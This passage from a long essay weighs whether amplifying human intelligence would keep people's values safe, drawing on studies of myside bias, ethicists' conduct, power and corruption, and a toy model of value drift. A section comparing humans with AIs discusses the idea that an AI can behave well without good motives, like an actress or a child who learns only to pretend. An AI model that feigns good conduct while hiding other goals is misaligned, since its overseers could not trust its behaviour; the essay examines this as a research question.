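Yudkowsky and Soares hope that amplified researchers would learn to notice their own rationalising, so it is useful to know whether intelligent people are already better at this. In a 2013 review of the research, Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak define myside bias as evaluating evidence, producing arguments and testing ideas in a way that favours what one already believes. In one experiment, they told American students about a German car that was unusually deadly to people in other vehicles, and about 78 percent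 wanted it banned from American roads. Other students read that the dangerous car was American and that Germany was considering a ban, and only about 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher test scores were just as biased as the rest, both in this experiment and across many other tasks.

This is surprising because intelligent people do better on most tests of reasoning. They are good at following an argument once they decide to examine it, but apparently no more inclined than anyone else to examine arguments for conclusions they like. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists finding flaws in one's own ideas among the skills that AI alignment needs and that correlate less with IQ than raw technical ability does.

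Dan Kahan and colleagues argued in 2017 that ability can make the problem worse. They showed 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Most people concluded that the cream worked, because 223 is the biggest number. But only 75 percent of those who used it improved, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't use it. People who were good with numbers noticed this more often. Kahan's team then presented the same figures as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. This time, numerate people did much better than others mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the liberals and conservatives who disagreed most were those who were good at maths. Plausibly, people accepted their first impression if they liked it and did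 the calculation if they didn't.

Replications have supported only part of this. Paul Connor and colleagues tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration instead of guns and found that people reasoned better towards answers they liked. They did not find that numerate people were more polarised, but they had fewer participants than planned. In a preregistered replication published in 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues also did not find that numerate people were more biased. It can be reasonable to look harder at a surprising result, because such results are more often wrong. So greater ability probably doesn't make self-serving reasoning much worse, but there is little sign that it eliminates it.

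### What trained moral reasoners agree on and do

Advocates of idealised values want people to think carefully about what matters. Professional philosophers have spent years doing this, though they are not the most intelligent people alive. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers in 2020 for the PhilPapers Survey. The percentages below include those who only leaned towards a view, and some respondents chose more than one answer or none of those offered.

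| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%, yes 18% |
| Is an ordinary first-trimester abortion permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13% |
| What should people eat? | Meat is fine 48%, vegetarian 26%, vegan 18% |

After more than two thousand years of argument, philosophers are split almost evenly between theories that base ethics on good character, on duties and on consequences. They agree far more about some practical questions, such as abortion. This fits the idea that people can share a rough conception of a decent society without sharing reflective goals. However, philosophers come from similar universities and tend to have similar politics, so their agreement about abortion may have little to do with philosophy.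 Their disagreement about theory may also make ethics look harder than it is, since philosophers build their reputations by disputing what others accept.

In a survey published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested whether studying ethics makes people behave better by comparing American ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. Sixty percent of the ethicists thought it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of other professors. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of other philosophers and 45 percent of other professors, and these differences were small enough to be chance. Ethicists were also no more likely to vote or to answer emails that appeared to come from students. Schwitzgebel had earlier found that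 obscure ethics books were about 50 percent more likely to be missing from libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists behaved no better on most matters, but they reported eating less meat. People may go into ethics because they find it hard to be good, in which case the ethicists might have behaved worse without studying it.

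Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided that problem by randomly assigning Californian students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. The share of campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among students who discussed eating meat, and stayed at 52 percent among the others. So moral argument can change what people do, at least when the request is specific and the alternative is on the same menu. The professors had encountered the arguments long before, so they may be a better guide to how much of that change lasts.

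### From differences between people to changes in one person

All this evidence comes from people within the ordinary range of intelligence or slightly above it. The highest band on the Swedish military test begins at IQ 126, so the records don't distinguish a man who scores 127 from one who would score 160. Proto and colleagues compared the upper and lower halves of a group of university students. The best-known research on much rarer ability, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, has followed 320 people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13, but it has mainly reported their degrees, patents and careers.

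Extending these results to people seven standard deviations above the mean would be guesswork. If each standard deviation adds 26 percent of the original rate of charitable giving, seven would nearly triple the rate. If each multiplies the rate by 1.26, seven would multiply it by five, which is impossible if more than a fifth of people already give. The data give no reason to prefer either formula, and the relationship could just as well flatten or reverse.

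It is also uncertain whether intelligence causes the good behaviour, even within the range researchers have observed. Intelligent people tend to have higher status, and *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people of higher social class are slightly more generous and cooperative. *Learning to give* (2026) finds that genes and shared upbringing both contribute to the link between education and helping others. Clever children also receive praise, good teachers and the trust of adults, any of which might make them kinder, and raising someone's intelligence at forty would not supply these childhood experiences.

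Comparisons of twins and siblings control for upbringing better than for influences outside the family. Parents and teachers may treat the brighter twin differently from the age of five, and the measured effect of intelligence would include the effect of that treatment. This might not matter for a child from an edited embryo, who would presumably be treated like the brighter twin, but it matters a great deal for an adult with an implant, who would not have been treated that way as a child.

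Lead pollution is a rare case of something changing the mental abilities of whole generations. Hans Grönqvist and colleagues followed 800,000 Swedish children as the country phased out leaded petrol, and found that those exposed to less lead grew up to commit less crime. But a sizeable part of the improvement came through non-cognitive skills, such as persistence and emotional stability. The usual methods of amplification would not target these, so the benefits of removing lead are a poor guide to the benefits of raising IQ alone.

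### The people above IQ 145

A commenter under *HIA and X-risk part 2* infers that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. The commenter estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and says that almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not trying to reduce the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Ten years ago they might never have thought about this risk, but the commenter no longer accepts that as an excuse. If the inference is right, amplified people would create more hard problems without getting better at choosing which to work on.

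The figure of 11 million is probably too high, because it assumes the whole world averages 100 on a scale that psychologists set in rich countries. Other estimates in the same discussion range from 1 million to 7.5 million. The argument works about as well with any of these estimates.

Benson-Tilsen replies that strategic competence, like wisdom, deep empathy and skill at organising large groups, is a rare ability that requires both high intelligence and other traits nobody has identified. People who have those traits can achieve much more with a higher IQ, while people who lack them need a lot of extra intelligence, and the right ideas, to compensate. He concludes that amplification is still very valuable, and that it is also worth learning how to encourage the other traits, for example through good parenting.

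The commenter's observation is compatible with a strong link between intelligence and concern about AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people in the world work on the problem and 500 of them are among the 5 million people with IQs above 145. Then 1 in 10,000 of the most intelligent people work on it, compared with about 1 in 1.8 million of everyone else. The most intelligent would be about 180 times as likely to work on it, even though almost none of them do. The observation does rule out the idea that an IQ of 145 is usually enough to lead someone to work on the problem.

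It also matters why the others stay away. Some may have examined the arguments and found them weak, in which case the commenter is treating disagreement as incompetence. Others may accept the arguments but prefer mathematics, or expect somebody else to deal with the danger. Only this second group would show that people can understand a danger to everyone and still not care enough to act, and nobody has counted them. Benson-Tilsen's reply works better if people lack judgement than if they lack concern, because more intelligence might help them see what matters but would not obviously make them give up work they enjoy.

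## Whether ordinary human motives stay safe with far greater ability

A gifted mathematician who ignores a danger to everyone because she prefers mathematics does little harm herself. If her abilities grew enormously, much more would depend on whether she cared about other people and went on caring. Yudkowsky and Soares think the people they want to amplify would. Their argument in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement amounts to this:

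1. The cleverest people have the same basic concern for others as everyone else.
2. Amplified people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as people today.
3. They would need to be only one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann, so they would not have to hold their minds together while growing millions of times larger.
4. The conflicts of interest that remained would be of a familiar and manageable kind.
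5. So amplified people would pose no major alignment problem of their own.

The conflicts Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind are principal-agent problems, which arise when someone acting for others has interests of his own. An estate agent, for example, may want a quick sale more than a good price. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such problems matter far more in a group that will build a superintelligence, and that people can reasonably worry about a power grab. They expect to manage the problems by choosing altruistic people, amplifying them slowly and designing their institution well.

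The evidence on personality broadly supports the first premise, since intelligent people are about as likely as others to be callous. But they also share everyone else's ambition, jealousy and wish for status. One forum commenter argued that anyone who is terrified of machines smarter than people should also be uneasy about people with IQs above 300 and ordinary status drives. Yudkowsky and Soares don't propose raising IQs nearly that high, but a smaller increase would also leave those drives in place.

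Yudkowsky himself gave a reason to doubt the second premise in his 2023 podcast interview. When the host asked about breeding people to be both friendlier and cleverer, Yudkowsky said it would help that many people are already nice, but warned that selecting for one trait also changes others correlated with it. He expected "weird stuff" to happen to people nicer than anyone has ever been, because they would fall outside the range that human psychology evolved to deal with. The same reasoning applies to people cleverer than anyone has ever been. One or two steps may be too few to cause anything very weird, but nobody has taken them.

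People with normal emotions can also reach alarming conclusions. Von Neumann was sociable and well liked, but around 1950 he favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. He may have sincerely believed that this would save lives. If so, his case shows that a person's good nature is a poor guide to what he will recommend.

The third premise deals with the danger that a mind will break down as it grows, but it doesn't limit the researchers' power. Even if their minds grow only a little, they could design a machine more powerful than any government, and its goals would depend on their choices. Small flaws in their values could therefore have very large effects.

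### Values in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, a programmer known for an early design for digital money, thinks human values may fail the way trained computer systems do. A program that recognises road signs usually works on pictures like those it learned from, but it may fail in heavy snow or when someone puts a few stickers on a sign to fool it. Human values also developed in a limited range of situations, through evolution and upbringing. Dai now thinks people may behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, with bad behaviour all around it, whereas he used to compare people's moral failures to software bugs that appear in rare cases.

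He gives the example of someone who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. She must decide whether she may switch it off, whether saving the game first makes a difference if she never intends to resume it, and whether she may stop one of two identical running copies. Her gut feelings developed without any such cases. Always leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because it might use up resources that could do far more good elsewhere.

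Dai wrote mainly about people who have powerful AI helpers, but amplified people could face the same problems without them. They might gain power faster than their moral understanding could develop, or invent pleasures they could not resist. A very clever person who tries to work out what she most wants is in effect searching for whatever her mind responds to most strongly. She could find something good, or something that merely fools her mind, as a sticker on a road sign can fool an image classifier. She might also produce mistaken moral arguments that she finds completely convincing.

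One researcher replied to Dai that people can notice when a situation is strange and stop to think, and that deliberate reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which it evolved. Another reader trusted instinct more, because if a man's theory of society implies that he should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, the feeling that killing so many people is wrong may be all that stops him. Dai concluded that reasoning and instinct check each other. The check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, or if a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai suggested that Nazism and cults succeeded by exploiting such failures.

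Higher intelligence would not obviously restore this check. Intelligent people show as much myside bias as others, so someone who wanted to believe a theory might only get better at defending it.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a forum post about enhancing people with brain implants, describes a patient with an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain. Pressing a button to activate it gave her erotic pleasure, and she did so often enough to neglect her obligations. The post treats such traps as less dangerous than those that leave a person effective, since someone who only presses a button does little to anybody else. By contrast, a person who lost her sympathy for outsiders could remain fully competent, and so able to harm them.

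Dai's worry is more serious the stranger the new situation would be. People have moved from villages to cities and from farms to offices without losing all moral sense, though they had generations to adjust. An amplified researcher who works in an ordinary laboratory and goes home to her family would mostly face familiar situations, while an emulation that could copy itself, edit its own pleasures and run a world full of simulated creatures would face almost entirely unfamiliar ones.

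### Two people's values at the extremes

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith applies one of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI to human beings. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, meaning that a powerful agent with slightly wrong goals could produce a future worth almost nothing. An agent whose goals left out people's dislike of boredom, for example, might fill the future with a single excellent experience repeated forever.

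Carlsmith traces this claim to an idea called extremal Goodhart. Two goals may rank the options people normally meet in the same way, but a very powerful agent chooses from a vastly larger set, which the two goals may rank differently. If they do, the option that is best by the slightly wrong goal is no better by the right goal than a random one, such as a random arrangement of all the matter in a galaxy, which would contain nobody.

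This argument applies to humans as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept two outcomes that Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future: endless repetition of the best experience, or happy lives with no contact with reality. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups read the same blogs and think in similar ways, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it of life.

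Carlsmith sees the same parallel between AIs and humans in how minds settle their goals. Soares expects the first humanlike AIs to be a tangle of conflicting drives, with final goals that depend on exactly how they resolve the conflicts. Human minds are rather like that too. Yudkowsky says reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals, so reflection could take an AI's goals almost anywhere. Carlsmith asks what would stop this from happening to humans. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to prevent it.

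Carlsmith does not accept that nobody could trust anyone else with the future. That would follow if every small difference in values were fatal, but then a person could not even trust her future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change her values. He thinks many humans would do far better than a paperclip-maximizing AI, and that much of the danger comes from assuming that one agent controls everything. People have always had different values, and they live together partly because nobody is strong enough to impose their own. But dividing power is not enough by itself, because people would still fare badly if everyone who held it was indifferent to them.

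### What a correlation of 0.9 can hide

Suppose Nina and Omar each score the same options on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. If Nina picks her favourite, Omar's expected score for that option is 0.9 times hers.

| Number of options | Omar's expected score if he chooses | Omar's expected score if Nina chooses |
|---|---|---|
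| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 4.38 |

The gap grows from 0.25 to almost 0.5, so their values diverge more as the number of options grows. Yet Omar does much better when Nina chooses from a million options than when he chooses from a hundred himself, so imperfect agreement is not enough to make a powerful person dangerous.

The result changes if Nina cares enormously about something rare. Suppose she and Omar agree exactly, except that one option in 100,000 includes a giant temple to her god, which is worth an extra 150 points to her and nothing to him. Their scores still have a correlation of about 0.9 across all options. Given a hundred options, they will almost always pick the same one. Given a million, about ten will include a temple. Nina will pick the best of these ten, which is worth only about 1.5 points to Omar.

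Her scores are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. If even rarer options were worth even more to her, she would choose those, and Omar could expect little better than the average option. This is a loss for him only if the average option is worse than what he already has. It probably isn't when they are choosing between charities, but an average arrangement of a galaxy could be fatal to him.

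Omar can do much worse than average if he and Nina want opposite things. Suppose each option provides some level of health for everyone and gives Nina some degree of control over Omar:

- Nina's score = 0.97 × health + 0.22 × control
- Omar's score = 0.97 × health − 0.22 × control

If health and control vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the two scores is again about 0.9. But health has a ceiling, because nobody can be better than perfectly well, while control might keep growing as Nina becomes more powerful. With health at a ceiling of 3 and control at 100, Nina's score is 2.9 + 22 = 24.9 and Omar's is 2.9 − 22 = −19.1. Omar's score falls below zero once control passes about 13. Nina and Omar agree about ordinary options almost entirely because of health, so Omar gets little warning from that agreement that they will disagree when control is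 high.

However, Nina might care about what Omar wants. A participant in the discussion *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, which responds to Carlsmith's essay, sees this as the main hope for humans. The participant argues that if one person's values include a concern for whatever the other values, the outcomes they each rank highest don't diverge.

How well this works depends on the form Nina's concern takes. If she adds half of Omar's score to her own, each extra point of control still gains her 0.22 − 0.11 = 0.11, so she will take as much as she can get. If she refuses any option that puts him below zero, she will stop at about 13. Most people treat some of their friends' wishes as such limits, and would not lock a friend up however much they gained by it. It is less certain whether they would treat billions of strangers the same way.

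Some conflicts also disappear once people have enough. Another participant imagines that everyone wants plenty of tasty food for themselves and doesn't care whether others starve. They could still all support a machine that feeds everyone. But this works only for wants that can be satisfied, as hunger can, and two people can't both satisfy a wish to be richer than everybody else.

### When kindness becomes a doctrine

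Kind people may also become dangerous by generalising their kindness. Each step in the following line of thought could look like moral progress to the woman who takes it:

1. She wants the people around her to be happy.
2. She decides that strangers' happiness matters just as much.
3. She sees no reason to favour people who already exist over people who could exist.
4. She learns that the matter and energy which keep one living person going could support a thousand happier simulated minds.
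5. She concludes that she should replace the living.

A commenter under *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* worries that kindness without a specific commitment to existing humans could easily turn into some form of utilitarianism, and that nearly every form would approve of using existing people's atoms for something else. The post's author replies that someone who wanted only to maximise pleasure would kill people for their atoms, but someone whose kindness had grown with her abilities probably would not, because killing people isn't kind to them.

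The reply is right that being kind to a person differs from increasing the total amount of happiness. Killing Fred is not kind to him, even if many happy minds replace him. A woman who keeps this distinction in mind will refuse the third step, because she owes Fred something that she does not owe to people who might never exist. But some thoughtful and sincere philosophers accept the third step, and the worry is that an amplified person might accept it too after long reflection.

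Today's utilitarians give practical reasons against killing people for the greater good. They might have miscalculated, the killing would terrify others, and the promised benefits might never arrive. These reasons would get weaker as someone's power and knowledge grew. People's safety would then depend on a reluctance to kill that doesn't come from the calculation. Another participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay thinks people use abstract theories mainly to justify what their basic feelings already tell them to do. If so, an amplified utilitarian who noticed that her theory required a massacre would probably change the theory. This is reassuring as long as amplification doesn't change her feelings and she doesn't come to see them as a bias.

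### Power and conduct

Greater ability often brings power over other people, which may change a person's motives even if the ability itself does not. Dai writes in the same discussion that he distrusts even his present self with unlimited power, and that he doesn't know how to reflect well except among people who are roughly his equals. Another participant suggests that the golden rule works because people who treat others badly may later need their mercy. That reason to be good doesn't apply to someone who will never need mercy.

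*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found that whether power makes people more selfish depends on their moral identity, meaning how central traits such as being fair and caring are to their self-image. In its laboratory experiment, students wrote about either an ordinary day or a time when they had power. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool, where more points meant a better chance of winning a prize. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5.

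A survey of working adults showed the same pattern. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of a decision, and people with a weak one less aware of it. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to start with altruistic people, and is evidence against amplifying whoever asks.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, Van Dijke and colleagues (2021) separated power over people, measured by the number of followers, from power to enforce one's will. The participants were 445 undergraduate business students, according to a summary of the same title by the business school CEIBS. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way, and leaders with more power to enforce their will acted more selfishly. Some evidence also suggested that having more followers increased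 selfishness by weakening moral reasoning. If that effect kept growing with the number of followers, someone whose decisions governed billions of people would be much more selfish, but an experiment with students can't show whether it does.

In a 2015 study, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders pay themselves more at the expense of their group. Those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not keep power from corrupting them. This does not contradict DeCelles and colleagues, because honesty isn't the same as moral identity. But it suggests that a team could choose people with good records and later find that they had changed.

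Power may also affect how people justify their actions to themselves. CEIBS mentions earlier research in which people who gained power tended to switch from judging actions by rules to judging them by outcomes when this benefited them. An amplified person might likewise adopt a moral theory based on total happiness partly because it permits what she already wants to do. *Power, Moral Clarity, and Punishment in the Workplace* argues that power makes right and wrong seem clearer, which can lead managers to punish people more severely. An amplified person who felt this clarity would be less likely to ask whether she was mistaken.

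Power doesn't always make people worse, as Sturm and Antonakis note in *Interpersonal Power*, a review of this research. It also frees them to act on the motives they already have. Most of these experiments gave students a little power for an hour or so, with little at stake, and asking people to remember a time they had power is a weak substitute for giving them a great deal of it. Stories from outside the laboratory are hardly better evidence. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one participant cited a young British lottery winner who spent much of his £9.7 million on drugs and parties as typical of what people want. Another participant found that the winner had also given £1 million each to his mother, his aunt and his sister.

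The power a person gains from greater intelligence can also depend on how many others are amplified. A single amplified person would have no equals. Twenty equally amplified researchers would have an advantage over everyone else but not over one another, so each would still have equals who could argue with her and stop her.

### Whether AI deserves the same trust

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares accuse them of applying a double standard. The accusation runs roughly like this:

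1. If good motives survive a large rise in intelligence in humans, they should also survive it in AIs.
2. Today's AIs learn from human writing and mostly behave well.
3. So much more intelligent AIs should behave well too.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion, because an AI that behaves well may not have good motives to preserve. In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky compared a language model to an actress, who does not become a vampire hunter by playing one. He argued that a system that learns to predict what anybody on the internet will write next has learned to play everyone. The host answered that children usually grow into the behavior their parents ask of them. Yudkowsky replied that his parents had tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew, and he had only learned to pretend.

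The host pointed out that most people keep the religion they grew up in. Yudkowsky answered that the religions that survive are those that suit human minds, and that many more children would leave a religion brought by aliens. A child who learns to be kind already has feelings that make kindness come fairly naturally, while an AI may learn the same behaviour without anything like those feelings.

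People also have better evidence about human motives than about an AI's. They know from experience what it is like to pity someone, and they have seen others make sacrifices that nobody would ever reward. A polite answer from an AI is much weaker evidence of its motives, because its makers trained it to give polite answers.

This reply justifies treating humans and present AIs differently because of what we know about their motives, not because of what they are made of. An accurate emulation of a human would have a human's motives even though it would be software. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AIs probably can too. It adds that nobody yet knows what code would give an AI good social motives. Until someone does, the critics can't assume that AIs have motives worth preserving.

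Carlsmith's challenge is harder to answer. If even the smallest difference in values is fatal at extreme levels of ability, being human is not enough to make someone safe, but if small differences are tolerable, an AI need not match human values exactly either. Yudkowsky and Soares need the differences between humans to be small enough to tolerate and those between humans and AIs to be too large. This is consistent, and it is plausible because human minds are more like each other than like AIs, but nobody has measured either kind of difference at such levels of ability.

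In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that alien motives would be dangerous in an AI that pursued long-term goals with extreme force, and that humanlike motives with minor flaws might be too. He answers that people don't need to build such an AI. The danger is also avoidable with amplified humans, as long as nobody lets one of them rule alone.

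## What psychological stability means and how it could fail

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine amplified people who are cleverer but otherwise much the same. An amplified person might instead lose touch with reality, swing between elation and despair, or gradually become someone her old friends would no longer trust. People call all of these instability, but they can happen separately, and the most visible kinds are often the least dangerous to others.

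### Four kinds of stability

A person is in touch with reality if her beliefs respond to evidence, including evidence that she is wrong. She has emotional balance if her moods fit her circumstances and pass when her circumstances change. Her character is continuous if her temperament, habits and ways of treating people change slowly enough that people who know her still recognise her. Her goals are reflectively stable if she would keep them after examining them, even if she could change them.

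The table gives a case in which each kind of stability fails and the others hold.

| What fails | Case |
|---|---|
| Contact with reality | A cheerful, considerate man becomes certain that his neighbours are recording him. He stays polite to them and goes on wanting what he always wanted. |
| Emotional balance | A nurse goes through months of despair. She knows that she is ill, her colleagues still recognise her in everything she does, and she still wants to look after patients. |
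| Continuity of character | After a head injury, a shy and cautious man becomes bold and talkative. He is clear-headed and even-tempered, and he wants the same things for his family as before. |
| Reflective stability of goals | A calm and sensible scholar reconsiders her life's purpose every few years, and each time she finds good reasons to replace it. |

Someone can also pass all four tests and be dangerous. Suppose a judge who used to pity the people she sentenced comes, over thirty years, to enjoy their fear. She follows evidence well, sleeps soundly and never loses her temper. No colleague could name the year she changed. She would refuse a pill that restored her pity, because she now regards pity as weakness. A psychiatrist might find nothing to treat, but her younger self would be appalled. Scrooge, by contrast, loses the continuity of his character in a single night and becomes a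 much better man.

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that people's goals shift all the time and that they are usually pleased about it, because they judge their new goals by those same goals. Another reader answered that learning to value new things is very different from losing one's empathy, which nobody would choose beforehand. Asking what the earlier person would have chosen is a fair test of whether her values have survived, but it doesn't reliably show whether they have improved, since a young bigot would also refuse to become tolerant.

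### A simple model of drift

How far a person's values drift depends on how many small changes accumulate and how strongly something pulls her back. A model with invented numbers illustrates this. It tracks one of her values, such as concern for strangers, on a scale where she starts at 0 and a thoroughly callous person is at 1. Chance events move her up or down by about 0.01 each subjective year.

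Random steps partly cancel, so the typical shift (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of time. After 1,000 years it is

0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32.

Now suppose that friends, habits and conscience undo 5 percent of her accumulated deviation every year. However long she lives, the typical shift then levels off at

0.01 ÷ √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.03.

This assumes that whatever corrects her has an accurate record of her original values. She may have only a memory of them, and memories change to fit the present. The last column of the table shows what happens if this memory moves 1 percent of the way towards her current values each year.

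| Subjective years | No correction | 5% correction towards her original values | 5% correction towards a memory that drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

An unreliable memory is still far better than nothing, but it only slows the drift.

Greater speed adds steps, so an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a brain takes 1,000 steps in a calendar year. Speed can also weaken the correction. If her friends live at ordinary speed and undo 5 percent of her deviation per calendar year, they undo only about 0.005 percent per subjective year. After one calendar year her typical shift would be 0.31, barely less than with no correction.

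A quality gain could make someone more or less stable. If she has stranger thoughts, each may change her more, which makes the steps larger. She may also notice changes in herself sooner, which makes the correction stronger. But to keep her typical shift near 0.03, the correction has to grow faster than the steps. If the steps double to 0.02, it must rise from 5 to about 20 percent a year. If the steps are larger than about 0.03, no yearly correction is enough, because a single year takes her past the limit before the correction acts.

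Steady pressure does more harm than random drift. If having power over others moves her 0.01 toward callousness every year, then without correction she is thoroughly callous after a century. With the 5 percent correction, she settles at 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2, which is still more than six times the typical shift from random steps of the same size.

Correction works against learning as well as drift. Suppose she realises that she has been ignoring some kind of suffering, and this moves her by 0.3. A force that undoes 5 percent of every deviation each year would remove half of that improvement in under fourteen years. It would be better to undo only the changes she has no good reason for, but someone has to judge which reasons are good. If she does it herself, her judgement may have changed too.

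### Stable in the wrong place

So far the model has had one resting point, at her original values. A mind might have several, like a surface with several hollows where a marble could settle. Suppose there are two, kindness at 0 and callousness at 1, and each year she moves 5 percent of the way towards the nearer one. Ordinary drift of 0.03 would almost never carry a kind person past the midpoint. But a war, a drug or a badly designed implant might push her to 0.6 all at once, and the force that used to keep her kind would then pull her towards callousness. Within about fifty years she would be very close to 1, and she would stay there.

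Bad values can therefore be just as stable as good ones, if a person is drawn back to them just as strongly. If an amplified person's values have hardly changed in a century, we can't infer from that whether they are decent.

Because there are several resting points, people also need not converge. If Anna starts at 0.45 and Bela at 0.55, they start almost alike, but after a century Anna will probably be near 0 and Bela near 1, unless chance took one of them across the middle early on. Each might examine her values and be satisfied with them, as the two versions of Ruth were after their year in the hospital and the care home.

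Nobody knows how many resting points human minds have, or what keeps a goal in place while everything around it changes. Benson-Tilsen thinks that AI researchers have badly underrated the second question. His argument amounts to this:

1. A highly capable mind needs a source of new knowledge.
2. Gaining that much knowledge changes the mind deeply, including parts that seemed fundamental.
3. While this happens, strong efforts to achieve various goals act on everything in the mind.
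4. Under those conditions, nothing lasts unless something about it makes it last.
5. So anyone who wants a goal to survive has to know what makes goals survive.

Benson-Tilsen expects these deep changes to come fairly soon and to be disruptive. A commenter doubted that even an extremely capable mind would think it worthwhile to rebuild itself from the ground up repeatedly. Benson-Tilsen answered that he has no idea what happens in the limit, but guessed that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would become stable in some important senses. His main claim was that the parts people now regard as a mind's core architecture would be overturned. His argument is about AI, and it applies less to a person with 50 extra IQ points. She would learn a great deal, but with a human brain, and people's love for their children has survived the move from hunting to farming to office work. The argument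 applies better to an emulation that revises its own workings, because the machinery behind such love could also change.

### Changing an evolved brain

Yudkowsky used to sound much more worried about enhancing people than he does today. In the late 2000s he argued roughly as follows:

1. Evolution tested human brains over thousands of generations, but only within a narrow range of conditions.
2. Testing makes a system robust mainly within the range that the tests covered.
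3. Each part of the brain works properly only if the other parts behave roughly as they do now.
4. Large enhancements would push several parts outside their usual range.
5. So something will probably break, and each further change is riskier because the earlier ones have used up some of the brain's tolerance.

His main example was Williams syndrome, which is caused by a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome are extremely sociable and show little of the normal fear of strangers. They often speak fluently, though some never learn simple arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested in *The Symbolic Species* that the back of the brain's outer layer is smaller than usual in these children, while the frontal part keeps its size. In his view, frontal signals, including some social emotions, therefore dominate the rest. If Deacon is right, changing only the proportions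 of a brain can change how someone feels about other people. One reader proposed instead that the children talk well because they practise the one thing they are good at, but conceded that practice would not explain their lack of fear.

Yudkowsky also pointed to psychosis, which drugs or even lack of sleep can cause. He thought that people who tried to upgrade themselves without fully understanding their brains would be racing against insanity. Some kinds of insanity might develop too slowly to show up in a short test on a copy. The most important danger for values is that a person's goals might shift gradually as her emotional balance changed, and she might never notice.

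Several readers thought that he overstated the case. People sometimes recover abilities after severe brain damage, so a brain might also absorb a small enhancement if it had a few years to adjust before the next one. Evolution faced limits that doctors do not, such as the width of the birth canal and the scarcity of food. Anyone who wanted only speed could accelerate every part of the brain equally, which would preserve the balance between the parts.

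Another reader pointed out a difficulty with this last suggestion. The brain has no single clock, and it learns partly by linking events that happen close together in time. If a friend smiles one second after an emulation tells a joke, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human waits about 17 subjective minutes for the smile. She might never learn to connect the two, even if every part of her brain were sped up equally.

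Yudkowsky was especially impatient with people who said they would like to be a hundred times smarter, as if that only required a larger brain. He made a similar complaint about AI in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), where he identified the field's greatest danger as the widespread belief that people already understand it.

He has since changed his emphasis. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, he and Soares favour human amplification, although they don't expect it to keep up with unrestrained AI progress. The change is smaller than it seems, because their proposal stops a step or two beyond Einstein, and in his 2023 interview he still expected strange results from people outside the range that evolution had dealt with. He has also become more pessimistic about AI. He had earlier treated AI and human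 enhancement as two hard paths. AI required extreme precision, while enhancement might succeed by trial and error but could also produce insane people with enormous power.

Yudkowsky's own argument implies that choosing or editing genes should be safer than inventing new brain parts, provided that engineers use variants that are already common. Natural selection has acted on each of those variants in millions of people, but never on a person with several thousand of the favourable ones together, which is roughly what a child seven standard deviations above the mean would need.

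### Where each method puts values at risk

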